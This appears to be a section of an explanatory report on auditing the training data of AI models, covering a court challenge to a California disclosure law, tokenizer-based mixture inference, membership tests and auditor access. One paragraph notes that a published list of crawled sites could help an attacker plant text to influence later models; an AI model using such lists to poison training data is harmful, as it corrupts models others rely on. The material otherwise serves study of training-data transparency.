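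On 4 March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues. According to AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta*, the judge found that xAI had not shown it had unique datasets, specific dataset sizes or proprietary processes whose value disclosure would destroy. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, which heard arguments on 18 November. The court had published no decision by 28 November, and the law remained in force. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law temporarily, so it will not settle the constitutional questions.

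Trade secrecy is a weak objection to publishing summaries as general as those filed so far. It is a stronger objection to publishing the details that would predict a model's behaviour, such as exact shares, repetition and quality filters, because a competitor could use them to build a similar model. The Commission left the exact mixture out of the template partly to protect such information.

Disclosure can also create security risks. A list of crawled sites might help an attacker choose where to plant text, although Wikipedia and other popular sites are obvious targets anyway. A list published after training can only help an attacker influence later models. Publishing the text itself would be riskier, since it could expose personal details, working passwords and hazardous information.

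### Estimating dates and mixtures from outside

Outsiders can estimate when a corpus ends by testing the model on events from different dates. Shankar (2026), in *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs & Pre-training Timelines*, gave models multiple-choice questions about events on particular days and looked for the point where errors rose. For GPT-5.4, the estimate agreed with the date OpenAI had published. Anthropic gives a cutoff of May 2026 for Claude Opus 5, but that model seemed to do no better on the questions than models with a January 2026 cutoff. The web contains little about an event at first, so a model may fail questions about recent events even if its corpus includes some text about them.

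A tokenizer can reveal something about the mixture of training data. Many developers build one by starting with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merging the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. The merge order therefore records which pairs were most common in the tokenizer's training text. Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, count the same pairs in samples of each language or type of text, then calculate what share of each would best reproduce the merge order.

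Suppose a tokenizer's text contains only English and code, and three pairs have these frequencies:

| Pair, in order of merging | English | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Two spaces | 1% | 10% |
| "th" | 3% | 0.5% |
| ");" | 0% | 4% |

If code makes up a share c of the data, two spaces have a frequency of 1 + 9c percent, "th" has a frequency of 3 − 2.5c percent, and the third pair has a frequency of 4c percent. The tokenizer merged two spaces before "th", so c must be at least 17%. It merged "th" before the third pair, so c can be at most 46%. A real tokenizer has tens of thousands of merges, which narrow the range much further.

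Hayase and colleagues estimated that about 60% of the text used to train GPT-3.5's tokenizer was code and that 39% of the text used to train GPT-4o's was in languages other than English. However, developers can train a tokenizer and a model on different text, or reuse an old tokenizer, as Meta did when it extended GPT-3.5's tokenizer for Llama 3. The method also cannot detect a type of text that the auditor did not think to test for, and it cannot show how often the model's training data were repeated, what order they were in or how the model was finetuned.

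### Membership tests

A membership test estimates whether a model was trained on a particular document. Training on a document makes its tokens more probable, so a model tends to have a lower loss on text it has seen. The simplest test uses the average loss over all tokens. Another, Min-K%, averages over only the least predictable tokens, such as the bottom 20%.

Low loss is a weak sign that a document was in the pretraining data, because a model may see a document only once among trillions of tokens. Ordinary text can also have a low loss without having been in the corpus. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026) tested a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model on scientific papers from the Pile, some used in training and some held out. Average loss had an AUROC of 0.53 and Min-K% had 0.54, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

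Their framework pools evidence from across a document:

1. It splits each paper into eight passages and combines several measures for each, weighted using documents whose membership is known.
2. It gives each passage a p-value, roughly the share of passages from unseen papers that look at least as familiar to the model.
3. It combines the p-values of the J passages into a score for the paper.
4. It compares this score with those of other unseen papers, which gives a p-value for the whole paper.

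The score in the third step is

score = (1/J) × Σ cot(π × pⱼ)

where pⱼ is the p-value of passage j. A p-value of 0.5 contributes nothing, while 0.001 contributes about 318. If one passage out of eight has a p-value of 0.001 and the rest have 0.5, the score is about 40, so the one familiar passage stands out. Taking a simple average of the p-values would almost hide it.

Niu and colleagues also tested the framework on finetuning data, treating each document as a single passage and comparing the finetuned model with its base model:

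| Training data | AUROC | Training documents detected with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers in pretraining | 0.76 | 15.6% |
| Synthetic text in finetuning | 0.85 | 15.2% |
| Medical questions and answers in finetuning | 0.97 | 53.5% |

On the scientific papers, averaging the combined evidence gave the same AUROC but detected only 7.4% of the training documents at that false-alarm rate. The new score is therefore most useful when false accusations would do serious harm. Niu and colleagues suggest that repeated exposure makes finetuning data easier to detect, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because the model was trained on the synthetic text ten times and on the medical records only twice.

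Detecting that a collection contains training documents is easier than identifying which documents they are. When half the papers in a collection of 100 had been in training, the framework always detected a difference from unseen papers, but it could identify fewer than 10% of the training papers individually.

These results depend on a suitable set of unseen documents. A publisher that compares its old articles with new ones may detect the difference in their dates rather than the effect of training. The framework also needs the model's probability for each token and some documents known to have been in training, which auditors of closed models often lack.

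Membership tests also work poorly for reinforcement learning, which changes how a model behaves more than what text it remembers. *Behavioral Canaries* (Chen, Yuan and Kairouz, 2026) instead tests markers that an auditor must place in documents and feedback before training. When marked examples made up 1% of the data, the method detected 67% of the models trained on the documents (confidence interval 33% to 77%), with a false-alarm rate of 10%.

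A positive membership test is useful evidence in a copyright dispute or when a benchmark may have leaked, but it does not show how the tested document affected the model.

### Open corpora as stand-ins

Researchers often study an open model and its published corpus in place of a closed model. This is most reliable for patterns that large corpora share, such as which facts are rare. An auditor can count how often each fact appears in the open corpus, then test whether the closed model does worse on the rare ones.

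A stand-in corpus is much less reliable for studying a developer's own choices. It cannot show whether a closed corpus contains a certain document, how often the developer repeated its best data, or what finetuning added. Even broad patterns may not match. For example, the patients in GPT-4's medical cases differed from those in RedPajama.

Causal claims need evidence from several open models of different sizes and designs, because some effects, such as emergent misalignment, appear in only some models. Closed models may also be far larger than any open model with a published corpus, and some effects of code and rare facts in the training data change with model size.

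### Access for auditors

Confidential access could give auditors the details that summaries omit. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that auditors need information about how developers train models, including the data. They also discuss technical, physical and legal safeguards against leaks. For example, an auditor could search and classify the training data on the developer's computers and publish only the results, such as the share of the data that is code or the number of test questions it contains.

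The auditor would also need to know that the corpus is the one the developer used. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes that developers give a verifier the data, the training code and saved copies of the model. The verifier can then repeat parts of the training and check that the results match the saved copies. The developer and verifier would need a lot of trust in each other, and the verifier would need enough computing power to repeat those parts.

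The Commission recommends much narrower access. When a copyright holder asks about a website missing from the public list, the developer would voluntarily disclose whether it had used protected content from that site. This could answer a question about one source, but it would not reveal the overall mixture of training data.

Developers could also publish the data without the model's parameters. Anyone could then search the corpus, train small models on parts of it and compare the results with the deployed model's answers. Without the parameters, outsiders could not finetune the deployed model to restore knowledge that its developer had filtered out. But the developer would need the right to republish the text, and competitors could train on it. A search service that returns only counts would avoid some of these problems, but it would not let auditors read documents in context.

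With either kind of access, finetuning data may be the best place to start, because these datasets are small and forecasts based on samples of them have had some success.
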